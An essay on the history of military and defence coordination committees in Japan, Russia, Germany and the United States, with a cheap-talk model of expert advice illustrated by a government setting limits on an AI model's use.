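Historians disagree about how divided the services were at the start. Kobayashi (1989), in *A Reconsideration of the "Imperial Defense Policy"*, argues that they cooperated closely in 1907 and that both saw Russia as the real enemy. The army would fight on the mainland while the navy protected the sea routes. Negotiations with the Finance Ministry reduced the totals to 19 divisions, five battleships and seven armoured cruisers, so civilians had some say. *The Imperial Defense Policy of 1907 Reconsidered* (1996) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. On this account, Giichi Tanaka,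 an army officer seeking to justify further expansion, combined a northward advance with a southward one, and the military imposed the result on the prime minister without first consulting him. The two accounts perhaps conflict less than they seem to, since a finance ministry can cut a shipbuilding programme even when the cabinet has no say in strategy.

If Kobayashi is right, the real split came later, as the services went on preparing for different wars. By 1940 the war plans were poor. The plan against the United States called for the navy to destroy American forces in the Far East and then intercept the American fleet, but included little else. A Japanese officer later called such plans "utterly nonsensical".

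### The Liaison Conference

After war broke out with China in 1937, Japan's army and navy staffs formed an Imperial General Headquarters, and civilian ministers arranged to meet the military chiefs in a Liaison Conference. The Conference's agreements became national policy because of who had made them. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Japanese Policy and Strategy Mid War* (1959) explains that the Conference had no place in the constitution and that its agreements had no legal force.

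Japan's defence council had the right members on paper, but none of them could overrule the others. The general staffs answered to the emperor, not the cabinet, and the emperor normally approved what his advisers had already agreed. The army and navy ministers were serving officers, and either could bring down the government by resigning. Even inside Imperial General Headquarters, the two services were separate sections that issued their own orders. They settled disputes by compromise, and the army, as the stronger service, usually got its way on matters it cared about.

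Members who could not agree often wrote both sides' aims into one document, a practice known in Japanese as *ryoron heiki*, or setting two arguments side by side. In July 1940 the Conference adopted *General Principles to Cope with the Changing World Situation*, which called for Japan to settle the war in China immediately and also to solve the "southern area problem" as opportunities arose. The southern area was mostly British, Dutch and French colonies with the oil and rubber Japan lacked.

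The argument among Japan's leaders reached a crisis when Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. *Japan's Decision for War*, a US Army history by Morton, says the foreign minister wanted to attack the Soviet Union, the army wanted to advance south, and the prime minister, Prince Fumimaro Konoe, wanted an understanding with the United States. President Roosevelt, who was reading decoded Japanese messages, called it "a real drag-down and knock-out fight".

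The decision of 2 July gave nearly everyone something they wanted. According to the text in *Japanese Imperial Policy*, Japan would advance south even at the risk of war with Britain and America, while continuing to negotiate. It would also arm against the Soviet Union and attack if Germany's campaign went well. One clause did set a priority, saying that preparations in the north must not seriously obstruct those for war with Britain and America. But the policy also committed Japan to occupying southern Indochina. When Japanese troops did so later that month, the United States froze Japan's assets, which in effect cut off its oil. Neither the government nor Imperial General Headquarters had expected this. The head of the navy's general staff told the emperor that the fleet had enough oil for a year and a half of war.

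The services now needed a common plan quickly. They considered four routes to the oil of the Dutch East Indies and rejected the first, a direct attack, as too risky. The navy preferred to take the Philippines first and then move on to Malaya. The army preferred to start with Malaya and attack the Philippines later, which might delay American entry into the war. In August they agreed to attack the Philippines and Malaya at the same time. Morton points out that this dispersed their forces and made timing much harder, and says they chose it because no other plan reconciled the two views.

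On 6 September, an Imperial Conference, which was a Liaison Conference held in front of the emperor, set a deadline. Japan would continue to negotiate, but if it saw no reasonable hope of success by early October, it would decide to prepare for war. The English versions of the decision differ in how firmly they commit Japan to war. *Shift of Emphasis* has Japan "determined to face a war", while *Lines of Action in the Execution of Japan's National Policy* has it acting "under the resolve to risk a war". Konoe apparently did not think he had agreed to fight, but General Hideki Tojo, the army minister, thought Konoe had.

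In October Konoe asked Tojo to accept a withdrawal from China to keep peace with America. Tojo refused, the navy minister would not commit himself, and Konoe resigned. Tojo succeeded him, and the emperor instructed him to reconsider everything. The Conference then met almost continuously and reached substantially the same decision on 5 November.

By then Japan had a detailed joint plan of attack but no single commander for it. Army and fleet commanders made a separate agreement for each operation. Only 11 of the army's 51 divisions went south, because the others had to hold China, guard Manchuria against the Soviet Union or garrison territory elsewhere. The services could still change plans together when they had to. In September 1943, after a run of defeats, the two staffs agreed to give up their outer positions and hold a shorter line from the Kuril Islands to Burma. This is the U.S. Naval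 Institute article's main evidence that the system was less rigid than Americans supposed. The staffs probably agreed more easily because Japan had few options left.

### Russia's Council of State Defence

Tsar Nicholas II created the Council of State Defence in 1905, when Russia was losing its war with Japan. His relative Grand Duke Nikolai Nikolaevich, a cavalry general with a reputation as a moderniser, chaired it. Peeling (2014), in *Nikolaĭ Nikolaevich, Grand Duke of Russia*, says the Council was meant to reform the armed forces, coordinate war planning and make the state security bodies work together. *К вопросу о реализации реформ в русской армии* (2025), a study of army reform in these years, describes the chairman coordinating the work of the war minister and the inspectors of the army's branches, and negotiating the army and navy budgets with the finance minister.

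Unlike Japan's Conference, the Council had a superior, Nicholas, who could settle any dispute, but he did not much want the Council to work. Peeling writes that he preferred departments to operate in isolation and answer only to him. The Council, the ministries and the two general staffs were never sure where one another's powers ended, often did not know what the others were doing, and competed with one another.

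The navy could bypass the Council from early on. Russian Battleships' *Naval Reorganization* (1906), a reprinted newspaper report, says that the chief of the new naval staff would be a permanent member of the Council and would work with the army's staff, but would also report to the tsar in person. Nicholas was fond of the navy, and he did not always like the Council's recommendations, which needed his approval. Russian Battleships' *The Defence Committee* (1908) reports that in March 1908 committees of the Duma, the Russian parliament, refused money for new battleships by 19 votes to 14 but approved new torpedo boats and submarines. They wanted the naval ministry completely reorganised and a programme fixed by law for several years before they would pay to rebuild the fleet.

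By 1908 the Council had improved soldiers' pay, shortened their terms of service and rid the army of some poor officers. Peeling attributes the Council's abolition to criticism from both the imperial bureaucracy and the Duma. The Council had also lost its most powerful member, the Grand Duke. Smagin (2014), in *Emperor Nicholas II and the Nikolayeviches Grand Princes*, records that he gave up the chair in July 1908 and that his friendship with the tsar collapsed the same year, probably over the faith healer Grigori Rasputin. Smagin does not connect the two events, but the quarrel could not have helped a council that depended on the tsar's goodwill.

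Russia's worst disagreement over strategy arose within the army, after the Council no longer existed. In 1912 the Grand Duke supported a group of generals who objected to the war minister's defensive plan. The two sides compromised on a plan to attack Austria-Hungary that left open a simultaneous attack on Germany. In 1914 Russia attacked both, and Peeling calls the resulting split of its forces disastrous.

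### Germany without a council

In Germany, only Kaiser Wilhelm II, who commanded both the army and the navy, was in a position to compare their plans. The army mattered more because Germany lay between France and Russia. But the Kaiser had envied the British fleet since childhood, according to 1914-1918-Online, and under him Germany spent heavily on turning a small coastal force into a major navy.

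Isegoria's *The Kaiser had limited authority over the land forces* says that the German navy reported to the Kaiser separately, did not coordinate with the army's General Staff and had little idea how it fitted into Germany's wider war plans. The post is only one blog quoting another, but the plans also suggest that the two services did not coordinate. The army meant to defeat France by marching through Belgium, which was likely to bring Britain into the war. The navy had built its fleet with Britain in mind but was not ready to fight it. In August 1914 the British army crossed the Channel without serious interference from German ships.

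Germany's leaders came close to discussing a single strategy in December 1912. The Kaiser called in his senior officers after Viscount Haldane, the former British war minister, warned the German ambassador that Britain would not stay neutral if Germany attacked France. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, wanted war "the sooner the better". Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the naval building programme, asked to delay it by a year and a half. The services did not agree on a common plan, and historians still argue about whether the meeting had anything to do with the outbreak of war in 1914.

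1914-1918-Online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions* finds that Germany's chancellor, the head of the civilian government, firmly led decisions about armaments through the War Ministry. Successive chiefs of the General Staff still exceeded their powers, for example by calling for preventive war. So civilians had a good deal of control over the size of the army but much less over how it would fight. Germany ended up with the same sort of divided strategy as Britain even though it had no defence committee, but we can't tell from this whether a committee would have helped.

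### The American Joint Board

The heads of the US War and Navy Departments set up the Joint Army and Navy Board in July 1903. *Records of Joint Army and Navy Boards and Committees*, an archive guide, describes it as an advisory body. In April 1904 the secretary of war, William Howard Taft, told the board to agree on a ranked list of practical problems that would need both services. The board's solutions would become war plans once both secretaries had signed them. The history blog Roads to the Great War (2025) calls this the first system of deliberate joint planning in American history.

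The Board had little or no effect on how the United States fought the First World War, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's account of their predecessor. The two secretaries revived it in 1919 with six members: the heads of the services, their deputies and their chief planners. They also gave it a working staff of officers and let it take up subjects on its own initiative, but gave it no more legal authority than it had in 1903.

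The U.S. Naval Institute's *Joint Army and Navy Operations Part I* (1924) argues that cooperation requires a permanent joint staff and a "common superior" to both departments, who can choose a course of action when they differ. The United States now had the staff, but the only common superior was the president, who could hardly settle every argument about coastal guns or aircraft. Between the wars the Board's planners rewrote War Plan Orange, the plan for a war with Japan, several times, but they never really resolved whether the army could hold the Philippines until the navy had fought its way across the Pacific.

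The Joint Chiefs of Staff took over most of this work in 1942. Like their Japanese counterparts, they could not force one another to agree. But according to the U.S. Naval Institute's comparison of the two systems, only the Americans had a procedure that produced agreement in all but exceptional cases, and a president who could decide the exceptions.

### The National Security Council and the quarrel of 1949

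Congress created the National Security Council in 1947 to advise the president on coordinating domestic, foreign and military policy. The president chaired it and kept the power to decide. The same law made the air force a separate service and put all three services under a secretary of defence. This formally created the common superior of 1924, but the secretary at first had few staff and limited powers.

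The services were soon fighting over money and atomic weapons. Global Security Review's *The Revolt of the Admirals* describes how the navy secretary, John Sullivan, asked a board of senior officers to design the navy for the 1950s. The navy wanted a very large aircraft carrier that could launch atomic bombers. The air force wanted more of its long-range B-36 bombers, and there was not enough money for everything. The service chiefs opposed the carrier two to one. In April 1949 the secretary of defence, Louis Johnson, cancelled it a few days after construction began.

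In this case someone with authority broke the deadlock, but the losers took the dispute elsewhere. Sullivan resigned. Admirals attacked the B-36 and the strategy behind it in congressional hearings that October. Admiral Louis Denfeld, the head of the navy, joined them and lost his post. Most of this happened outside the National Security Council. Congress had meanwhile strengthened the secretary of defence, removed the heads of the service departments from the Council and given the Joint Chiefs a non-voting chairman.

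### What Goldwater-Nichols changed

The Joint Chiefs continued to advise as a group for nearly four decades. Each of them except the chairman also ran a service, and critics complained that their papers were acceptable to every service but useless to presidents. In April 1980 an attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran ended with eight men dead at a desert landing site. The units involved came from different services and had never fully rehearsed the mission. General David Jones, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, publicly called for reform in 1982. In Grenada in 1983, some army and navy units could not talk to each other by radio. Congress passed a reform law, the Goldwater-Nichols Act, in 1986.

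The Act made the chairman the principal military adviser to the president, the secretary of defence and the National Security Council. He no longer needed the other chiefs to agree on the wording of his advice, although they could still submit dissenting opinions. The Joint Staff, which had served the chiefs collectively, now worked for him.

Orders go from the president to the secretary of defence and then to a combatant commander, an officer who leads forces from all the services in one region or for one function. The chairman may pass the orders on, but the Act did not put him in command. The service chiefs recruit, train and equip the forces but do not direct them in war. The Act gave combatant commanders much firmer control over the forces they received, whichever service sent them. It also made a posting outside an officer's own service a normal requirement for promotion to general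 or admiral, which gave ambitious officers a reason to want one.

Under this arrangement, the person who plans a campaign no longer defends a service's budget as well. Sir Arthur Wilson did both for the Royal Navy in 1911.

Supporters of the Act usually point to the Gulf War of 1991, when General Norman Schwarzkopf commanded the American forces of every service and one officer planned most of the air campaign. In Vietnam, the air force and navy had divided the North into separate bombing zones. Command had improved, but it is hard to say how much of the victory this explains, because the United States also had months to prepare, a decade of high spending behind it and a much weaker opponent. Some of the old problems also remained. For example, the navy's carriers could not receive the daily air plan electronically, so aircraft had to deliver it to them.

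One objection to the Act is that a chairman who speaks for everyone may hide a disagreement the president ought to hear about. Another is that it mostly reorganised the Pentagon, so it did little about divisions between the Pentagon and other departments. In 2003 American forces worked together well enough to take Baghdad in three weeks, but the government had no settled plan for running Iraq afterwards. The State Department had spent months studying that question, and the Pentagon largely set that work aside. On the evidence so far, Goldwater-Nichols improved how the United States conducts campaigns more than how it chooses strategy.

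### The limits of the comparison

Governments seldom create these bodies when things are going well. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *'Defective at the Top'* cites the airman Billy Mitchell's remark that fundamental military changes seem to come only after disaster in war or public anger. Russia's Council followed defeats by Japan, Britain's Committee followed the Boer War, and Goldwater-Nichols followed the deaths in Iran. Countries with defence councils are therefore likely to have had serious problems before creating them, so a simple comparison with countries without councils would make councils look worse than they are.

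Comparing one country before and after a reform avoids some of this, and the United States after 1986 is the best available example. But it is only one example, and the enemy, the weapons and the budget changed along with the law. Some of the other evidence is also thin. As late as 2004, Godin, whose thesis covers the Joint Board's first sixteen years, wrote that no comprehensive history of the Board existed.

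The cases are more useful for ruling out explanations than for proving them. Germany's experience rules out committees as the cause of divided strategy. The tsar and the Kaiser could both have imposed a single plan and did not, so having somebody with the power to decide is not enough. It is harder to show that such a person is necessary. Japan had nobody who would decide and the wartime United States did, but the two countries differed in so many other ways that the contrast is weak evidence.

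Hindsight also affects which plans look divided. Imperial Russia, Germany and Japan all lost the wars they had planned for. Japan had two dangerous potential enemies, and preparing for both was not obviously foolish in 1907. If Japan had won, historians might well call the same policy prudent.

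## Why do coordinating committees so often leave strategy divided?

Members of a coordinating committee still depend on the organisations that sent them for their budgets, staff, information and careers. They therefore tend to defend those organisations, win agreement by accepting one another's plans, and hold back awkward facts. If they do reach a conclusion, they may not have to follow it, or somebody may make the real decision outside the committee. The head of government could settle the matter but often has good reasons to wait. Some scholars nevertheless think governments need more open disagreement among their advisers.

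### Members answer to their own organisations

The best-known account is the political scientist Graham Allison's *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968). He objected to explaining a government's actions as though one person had chosen them. He described officials who bargain with one another, each with some power and a different side of the problem in view. Sometimes one group wins, but more often the groups pull in different directions and the government does something that none of them intended.

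Allison adopted the maxim "where you stand depends on where you sit". He thought an official's job reliably predicted the official's opinion, especially on budgets and weapons. In the 1949 quarrel over bombers and aircraft carriers, Admiral Arthur Radford testified that the B-36 bomber was a bad gamble with national security. The air force secretary said it could destroy distant targets that ground armies might need years to take. Both men could have been sincere, since people who spend every day on one organisation's problems tend to see the national interest from that organisation's point of view. In *Bureaucratic Politics* (1972), Allison and Morton Halperin developed the idea into a general framework for studying foreign policy.

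A committee member who looks beyond his own organisation's interests can lose its support. Admiral Denfeld, who lost his post as head of the navy in the same quarrel, had first tried to stay on good terms with the secretary of defence. *Defense Organization* (1985), a Senate Armed Services Committee staff study, describes how Radford took over as the navy's spokesman while Denfeld grew isolated and finally sided with the rest of the navy. The study also cites a 1978 review, according to which a service chief could hardly ask for more carriers in his own budget and then agree in committee to give them up for another service's programmes.

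Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defence, disagreed. The Los Angeles Times' *Weinberger Rejects Disbanding of Joint Chiefs of Staff* (1985) reports his testimony that the chiefs he had worked with were not solely concerned with protecting their services. Admiral James Holloway, a former head of the navy, defended the chiefs' double role because he thought that, being responsible for the readiness of their forces, they should help decide how to use them. Weinberger's chiefs may well have been public-spirited, but their position put pressure on them to protect their services, and Denfeld gave in to that pressure after trying hard not to.

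### Agreement by accepting everyone's plan

Members who can't defeat one another can still trade. The Joint Chiefs needed unanimity for all but the most routine decisions, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Background Material on Structural Reform of the Department of Defense* (1986), and this led to log-rolling, in which each member supports the others' projects in return for support for his own. (The House staff were collecting criticisms and did not aim for balance, but the Senate study also found that unanimity produced weak compromises.)

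In *Myths of Empire*, Jack Snyder (1991) uses log-rolling to explain why industrial great powers kept expanding when expansion was making them less safe. Groups with narrow interests in colonies, armaments or economic self-sufficiency formed coalitions in which each got the part it cared about. Each group enjoys most of the benefit of its own project but bears only a share of the total burden, so the coalition can adopt a programme that no member would have chosen alone. The coalition then needs a justification for the whole programme, and in Snyder's cases this was the belief that only expansion could make the country secure. Japan's defence policy of 1907, which named the preferred enemies of both the army and the navy, may have been a trade of this kind.

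Budgets can prevent conflict in much the same way. *Bad Idea*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that American administrations since Kennedy's have tended to give the military services roughly constant shares of defence spending. Each service then has more to gain from a bigger total than from attacking a rival's programme, and civilian leaders write strategy documents that threaten no service's funding.

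Majority voting would prevent any single member from demanding concessions in exchange for agreement. But when the Joint Chiefs voted against a new carrier in 1949, the navy's admirals took their case to Congress.

### Conclusions that nobody has to follow

The army and navy ignored the American Joint Board's advice whenever it seemed to favour one department over the other, even if it was militarily sound (Wood, 2026, *Competition and Shirking in the Provision of Defense*).

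Giving a committee the power to bind its members solves only part of this problem, because members may not fully carry out its decisions. Wood cites the economist Gordon Tullock, who imagined an organisation with ten levels in which people at each level carry out 90 per cent of their orders. Staff at the bottom carry out only about 35 per cent of what the leader wanted. In practice, people are more selective about which orders they disobey. Early in the Cold War, the US air force was ordered to plan bombing that would slow a Soviet advance across Europe. It instead planned attacks on targets inside the Soviet Union, the kind of bombing it had always preferred.

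People who need a decision will often bypass a committee that cannot make one. During the Vietnam War, the American commander in Saigon formally reported to the Pacific commander in Hawaii. The army proposed that he report directly to Washington, but the Joint Chiefs could not agree, so the formal arrangement stayed in place. The House staff describe a second link that developed between Washington and Saigon, less official than the formal chain of command but with more authority. Before 1914, the British army had likewise held talks with France outside the Committee of Imperial Defence.

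### Leaders have reasons to wait

Allison observed that presidents often do best by deciding as little as possible and keeping their options open. They have too many problems and too little time, and some uncertainties clear up if they wait. Choosing also means that one group of supporters loses. This makes Asquith's behaviour after the August 1911 meeting easier to understand. But organisations keep preparing their own plans while the leader waits, and each month of preparation makes those plans harder to abandon.

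Sometimes a question never reaches the leader. *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (George, 1972) cites the political scientist I. M. Destler on American biological weapons. Only the army really wanted them, mainly the branch that specialised in them. Yet for years neither the secretary of defence nor the secretary of state would accept the political consequences of recommending a change, so the matter did not reach the president. It reached Richard Nixon after his White House began ordering formal studies from the departments, and he renounced the weapons.

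### How much can an interested expert tell a committee?

A committee also depends on what its members choose to tell it. Admiral Wilson kept the details of his plan from ministers in 1911, and Wood reports that the Joint Chiefs have refused to show secretaries of defence the records of their deliberations. Experts can give answers that favour what their own organisation wants to do.

In October 1962 President Kennedy asked whether American aircraft could destroy the Soviet missiles in Cuba with a small, precise attack. General Walter Sweeney of the air force told him that nobody could guarantee more than 90 per cent success. According to Allison, the air force had never studied the small attack in detail. It had prepared a much larger one, with as many as 500 flights, because its planners classed the missiles as "mobile". Civilian experts checked the following week and found that the missiles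 would take six days to move. By then Kennedy had chosen a blockade, partly because of the estimate from the air force, which on Allison's account had wanted a large attack.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a decider can learn from an expert whose interests differ slightly from the decider's. Suppose a government has to decide how freely people may use a new AI model, on a scale from 0 (no use) to 1 (no restrictions). The "state" is the loosest use that is still safe, and it is equally likely to lie anywhere on the scale. The expert, perhaps the model's developer, knows the state. The government wants its decision to match the state, and its loss is the square of any gap. The expert wants the decision to equal the state plus a fixed amount, *b*, and its loss is the square of the gap from that target. Both sides know *b*. The expert can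 make any claim without penalty, and the government cannot check it.

If *b* were 0.05 and the government believed any number it heard, an expert who knew that the state was 0.40 would report 0.45. The government would learn to subtract 0.05, so the expert would report 0.50, and so on. The government therefore could not safely take any exact number at face value.

A vague report can be credible, because the expert can exaggerate only by a large step. With *b* = 1/20, the most informative arrangement has three possible reports:

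| State | Expert's report | Government's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.13 | "Strict limits" | 0.07 |
| 0.13 to 0.47 | "Moderate limits" | 0.30 |
| 0.47 to 1 | "Loose limits" | 0.73 |

The government picks the middle of whichever band the expert reports, since that is its best guess of the state. An expert who knows that the state is 0.40 and wants a decision of 0.45 can get 0.30 by telling the truth or 0.73 by exaggerating, and so does better by telling the truth, because 0.30 is closer to 0.45.

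An expert whose state falls exactly on a cut point must be indifferent between the two neighbouring reports, so the expert's ideal decision (the cut point plus *b*) must lie halfway between the midpoints of the two bands. This makes each band 4*b* wider than the one below it. With *b* = 1/20, the three bands have widths *w*, *w* + 0.2 and *w* + 0.4. These must add up to 1, so *w* is about 0.13 and the cut points are about 0.13 and 0.47. Four bands would not fit, because the extra widths alone would add up to 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2. With *b* = 1/4, the second band would have to be 1 wider than the first, which leaves no room for the first, so the government learns nothing, however much the expert knows.

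Three bands is the maximum, but any smaller number is also possible, as Columbia University's lecture notes on the theorem explain. Two sides that expect nothing useful from each other can therefore be stuck with no communication even when *b* is small. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the original proof, but the theorem itself was correct.

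The numbers are also awkward for advisory committees, because the government would do better to let the expert decide than to take the expert's advice. The government's average squared error is about 0.083 with no advice and 0.016 with three bands. If the expert decided, the error would be 0.0025, because the decision would always be too loose by exactly 0.05. Even with *b* = 1/4, delegation would do better than deciding without information (0.0625 against 0.083). But this assumes that the expert is never wrong about safety and that everyone knows the size of the bias. It also assumes that a decision that is slightly too loose is no worse than one that is slightly too strict, which might be badly wrong for a dangerous model.

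The model covers a single conversation, but an expert who expects to advise the same government for years may tell the truth now in order to be believed later. The model also rules out evidence that the government could check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts it with another family of models, dating from 1981, in which experts can withhold information but cannot lie. In those models, a government that knows a test took place will be suspicious if it sees no result, because a developer with a reassuring result would want to show it. If the work is secret, however, it may not be possible for anyone to check such evidence.

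Crawford and Sobel's model also has only one expert. If a developer wants looser rules than the government does and a security agency wants stricter ones, the government may learn more from hearing both than from hearing only one. It loses this advantage if the developer and the agency settle their differences before advising it.

### The case for keeping disagreement

President Roosevelt discovered the value of a second opinion in the Second World War. Wood recounts that he came to prefer the advice of the British chiefs of staff, partly because detailed staff studies supported it. He had not noticed how little staff work his own chiefs had done until he saw the British studies. The American chiefs soon began to produce studies to compete.

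On one view, a committee that agrees too easily deprives its leader of information. CSIS cites Samuel Huntington, a political scientist who doubted that rivalry between services weakened civilian control. In the 1950s, when the air force took almost half of the defence budget, Huntington noticed that each service chief criticised how the president had divided the money but not the overall limit. The services also had good reason to expose flaws in one another's weapons. In The Wilson Quarterly's *Let 'Em Fight*, the political scientist Harvey Sapolsky similarly argues that the services opposed the Goldwater-Nichols reform of 1986 but later embraced cooperation because it stopped civilians from playing them off against each other.

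Rivalry can also change what an organisation is willing to do. In 1951 the US air force finally took on the task of slowing a Soviet advance, after one of its generals saw that the army and navy might otherwise develop nuclear weapons to do it. The success of the air force's Minuteman missile pushed the navy to cut delays in its own submarine-launched missile, Polaris. An enemy could not easily find the submarines, so the United States could retaliate even after an attack had destroyed its forces on land.

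Supporters of competition picked out these successes, and Wood admits that rivalry might just raise the defence budget if Congress never moved money from the worse performers to the better ones. Rivalry can also help a leader hear only what he wants. When the Joint Chiefs proposed sending 90,000 more servicemen to Vietnam, President Johnson wanted a smaller commitment for electoral reasons. The head of the Marine Corps broke with the Joint Chiefs and offered a plan for 5,000 marines, which Johnson accepted.

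Agreement can be dangerous too, because if a shared strategy is wrong, everyone following it is wrong at once. George cites James Thomson, who wrote that Johnson's advisers converged on bombing North Vietnam although Johnson had asked for all the options. Other accounts suggest that Johnson had made it clear he did not intend to lose South Vietnam, so his advisers would have known which options he wanted. If the advisers had been divided, at least one of them would have had a reason to look for a better policy, though they might not have found one.

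George's answer was "multiple advocacy", a debate that the president organises. George gave the president three tasks: to make sure somebody argues for each serious option, to compensate for differences in the advocates' resources, and to catch failures in the process before they affect the choice. The second task matters because the side with the better staff or speaker may win with the worse plan, as Admiral Fisher had feared in 1903. One process failure is the "straw man", an option that officials include only to make their favourite look sensible.

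The evidence for this is suggestive but fairly thin. In one experiment that George cites, Joseph Bower formed 58 committees of three business students and had them allocate investment budgets. Members shared the same goals in some committees but not in others. Conflict helped somewhat in solving the problem, but severe conflict made agreement less likely. George thought that a leader who listened to the argument and then decided might keep the benefit without the deadlock, but Bower tested only unanimity and majority voting. George also reports that two of his students, who knew how both crises had turned out, compared Kennedy's handling of the Bay of Pigs and the Cuban missile crisis with a psychologist's rules for running a discussion, such as protecting minority opinions and asking for a second solution. They found that Kennedy broke most of the rules before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion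 of Cuba in 1961 and followed them in the missile crisis.

*Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making*, a later review of three decades of research, found that devil's advocates (people who argue against the prevailing view) help somewhat but are hard to use well. It also warned that advisers can fight so destructively that the president would be no better off than with advisers who always agreed.

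### Divided advice and divided action

Much of the argument for rivalry concerns advice, whereas the worst coordination failures involve action. CSIS makes this distinction. It wants the services to compete for money and missions but would leave joint commanders' operational powers alone. A president can benefit from hearing the navy and the air force disagree about bombers, but it does not help pilots and soldiers when the two services carry out different plans in the same war.

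The House staff counted four separate American air wars in Southeast Asia. The commander in Vietnam ran one, the Pacific commander ran two through separate navy and air force commands, and a command in Omaha, Nebraska, controlled the B-52 bombers. During the evacuation of Saigon in 1975, one command on land and another at sea set different start times for the operation, which caused confusion and delay.

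The disagreement is hard to confine to advice, because organisations begin to act on their own recommendations before anyone has approved them. They order equipment, train people and make arrangements with allies. Some of this duplication is harmless or even useful. The United States could build both Minuteman and Polaris missiles, and each still worked if the other failed. But Britain's six regular divisions could not be in France and on ships off the German coast at the same time.

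## What happened when scientists and companies joined defence decisions?

Nearly everyone on the committees described so far worked for the state as a minister, official or officer. Since 1945 the United States has also asked outsiders for advice on defence, first the physicists who built the atomic bomb and later the heads of telephone and computer companies. The government learned much from them, and companies sometimes fixed a weakness after a secret briefing. But the outsiders could not stop a decision they opposed. In October 1949 the government's leading nuclear scientists advised against building a hydrogen bomb, but President Truman ordered the work to go ahead three months later.

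### The Interim Committee of 1945

In early May 1945 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, formed and chaired a committee to recommend how to use the atomic bomb and what to do about atomic energy after the war. OSTI's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb*, a US government history, lists the other members as three scientists who ran wartime research (Vannevar Bush, James Conant and Karl Compton), one senior official each from the navy and the State Department, and James Byrnes, a future secretary of state. Four physicists from the bomb project, J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, advised them as a Scientific Panel. The committee needed their expertise, but the Nuclear Museum says the panel also served to calm other project scientists, who were increasingly unhappy about military use of the bomb.

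Companies had a smaller part. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb's development, the committee met on 1 June with executives from DuPont, Tennessee Eastman, Westinghouse and Union Carbide, which had helped to build and run the project's factories. The committee wanted to know how long the Soviet Union would take to build similar factories, which the executives could probably estimate better than any general.

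The main dissent came from people who were not at the meeting. In a June report, a group at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, proposed showing the bomb to observers from many countries in an uninhabited place before using it on Japan. They warned that a surprise attack would make other countries trust the United States less and would start an arms race. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago work, passed the report to Stimson's office with a note pointing out that it did not mention the lives that using the bomb might save.

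In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (16 June 1945), the Scientific Panel said it could think of no technical demonstration likely to make Japan surrender. Five days later the committee sided with the panel and recommended using the bomb as soon as possible, without warning, against a war plant surrounded by other buildings. The panel had also wanted the United States to inform its allies first, but according to *The Manhattan Project*, the committee suggested only that Truman mention a new kind of weapon when he went to Berlin in July. Ralph Bard, the navy's representative on the committee, then reconsidered and argued unsuccessfully for warning Japan.

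Franck's group may have been wrong about what a demonstration would achieve. But four physicists had no special qualification to judge whether Japan's leaders would surrender after hearing about an explosion in a desert, which was a question about Japanese politics. The dissenters could reach the committee only through senior colleagues who disagreed with them. If each AI company sent its chief executive to a coordinating body, the objections of the company's engineers could fail to reach it in the same way.

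### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

After the war, Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which gave control of the bomb programme to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission of five full-time members. The president appointed them with the Senate's consent and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commission had executive powers and owned all the fissionable material in the country (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear explosion), along with nearly all the factories that could produce it. The Act also created three committees to advise or watch over the commission.

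The president appointed the General Advisory Committee's nine civilian members to six-year terms. They chose their own chairman and met at least four times a year. They advised the commission on scientific and technical matters, but it was free to ignore their advice.

The armed forces got much stronger rights through the Military Liaison Committee, and the war and navy secretaries chose its members. The commission had to consult this committee and keep it "fully informed" about anything the committee considered relevant to military uses, such as making and storing bombs or dividing up fissionable material. Because the officers decided what was relevant, the civilians could not keep a subject from them by calling it research. In return, the officers had to tell the commission about all atomic work in the army and navy.

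Suppose the commission wanted to send plutonium to a research laboratory and the officers wanted it for bombs. The officers could first object in writing. If that failed, they could refer the dispute to the secretaries of war and the navy. If either secretary agreed with them, he could take it to the president, whose decision was final. The officers could use the same procedure if they thought the commission had wrongly failed to act. But they had no veto, and the law did not suspend the commission's plan while the president considered the appeal.

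Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence had neither of these rights in 1911, when Admiral Wilson withheld the details of his plan and the meeting ended without a decision. The right to information mattered as much as the right to appeal to the president, because an appeal is little use to people who don't know what the other side is doing. Even with both rights, they could face delays if the president was slow to decide.

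Congress oversaw the Atomic Energy Commission through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had nine senators and nine representatives. No more than five members from each chamber could belong to the same party. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". Nearly all bills on atomic energy went to the committee, which could hire its own experts and compel witnesses to testify.

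The scientists had no right of appeal. As President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* points out, the Act also made the president the mediator between civilians and the military but set no rules for using the weapons, although their use had occupied the Interim Committee. Under Eisenhower and later presidents, the military took custody of nearly the whole stockpile but still needed presidential authority to use it. According to the U.S. Code, Congress repealed the provisions for the two expert committees decades later, the General Advisory Committee's in 1977 and the Military Liaison Committee's in 1986.

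### Should the United States build a hydrogen bomb?

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Some American physicists, among them Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, wanted to respond by building a bomb called "the Super", which would use an ordinary atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The commission asked the General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer by then chaired, for its opinion. Eight of the nine members met on 29 and 30 October and heard from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the chairman of the Military Liaison Committee and a senior State Department official, among others.

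The General Advisory Committee (1949) judged that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. It expected the bomb to be some hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones and to damage hundreds of square miles. Adding more deuterium, which was cheap, would make it more powerful still. The only way to find out whether a design worked was to build a bomb and explode it.

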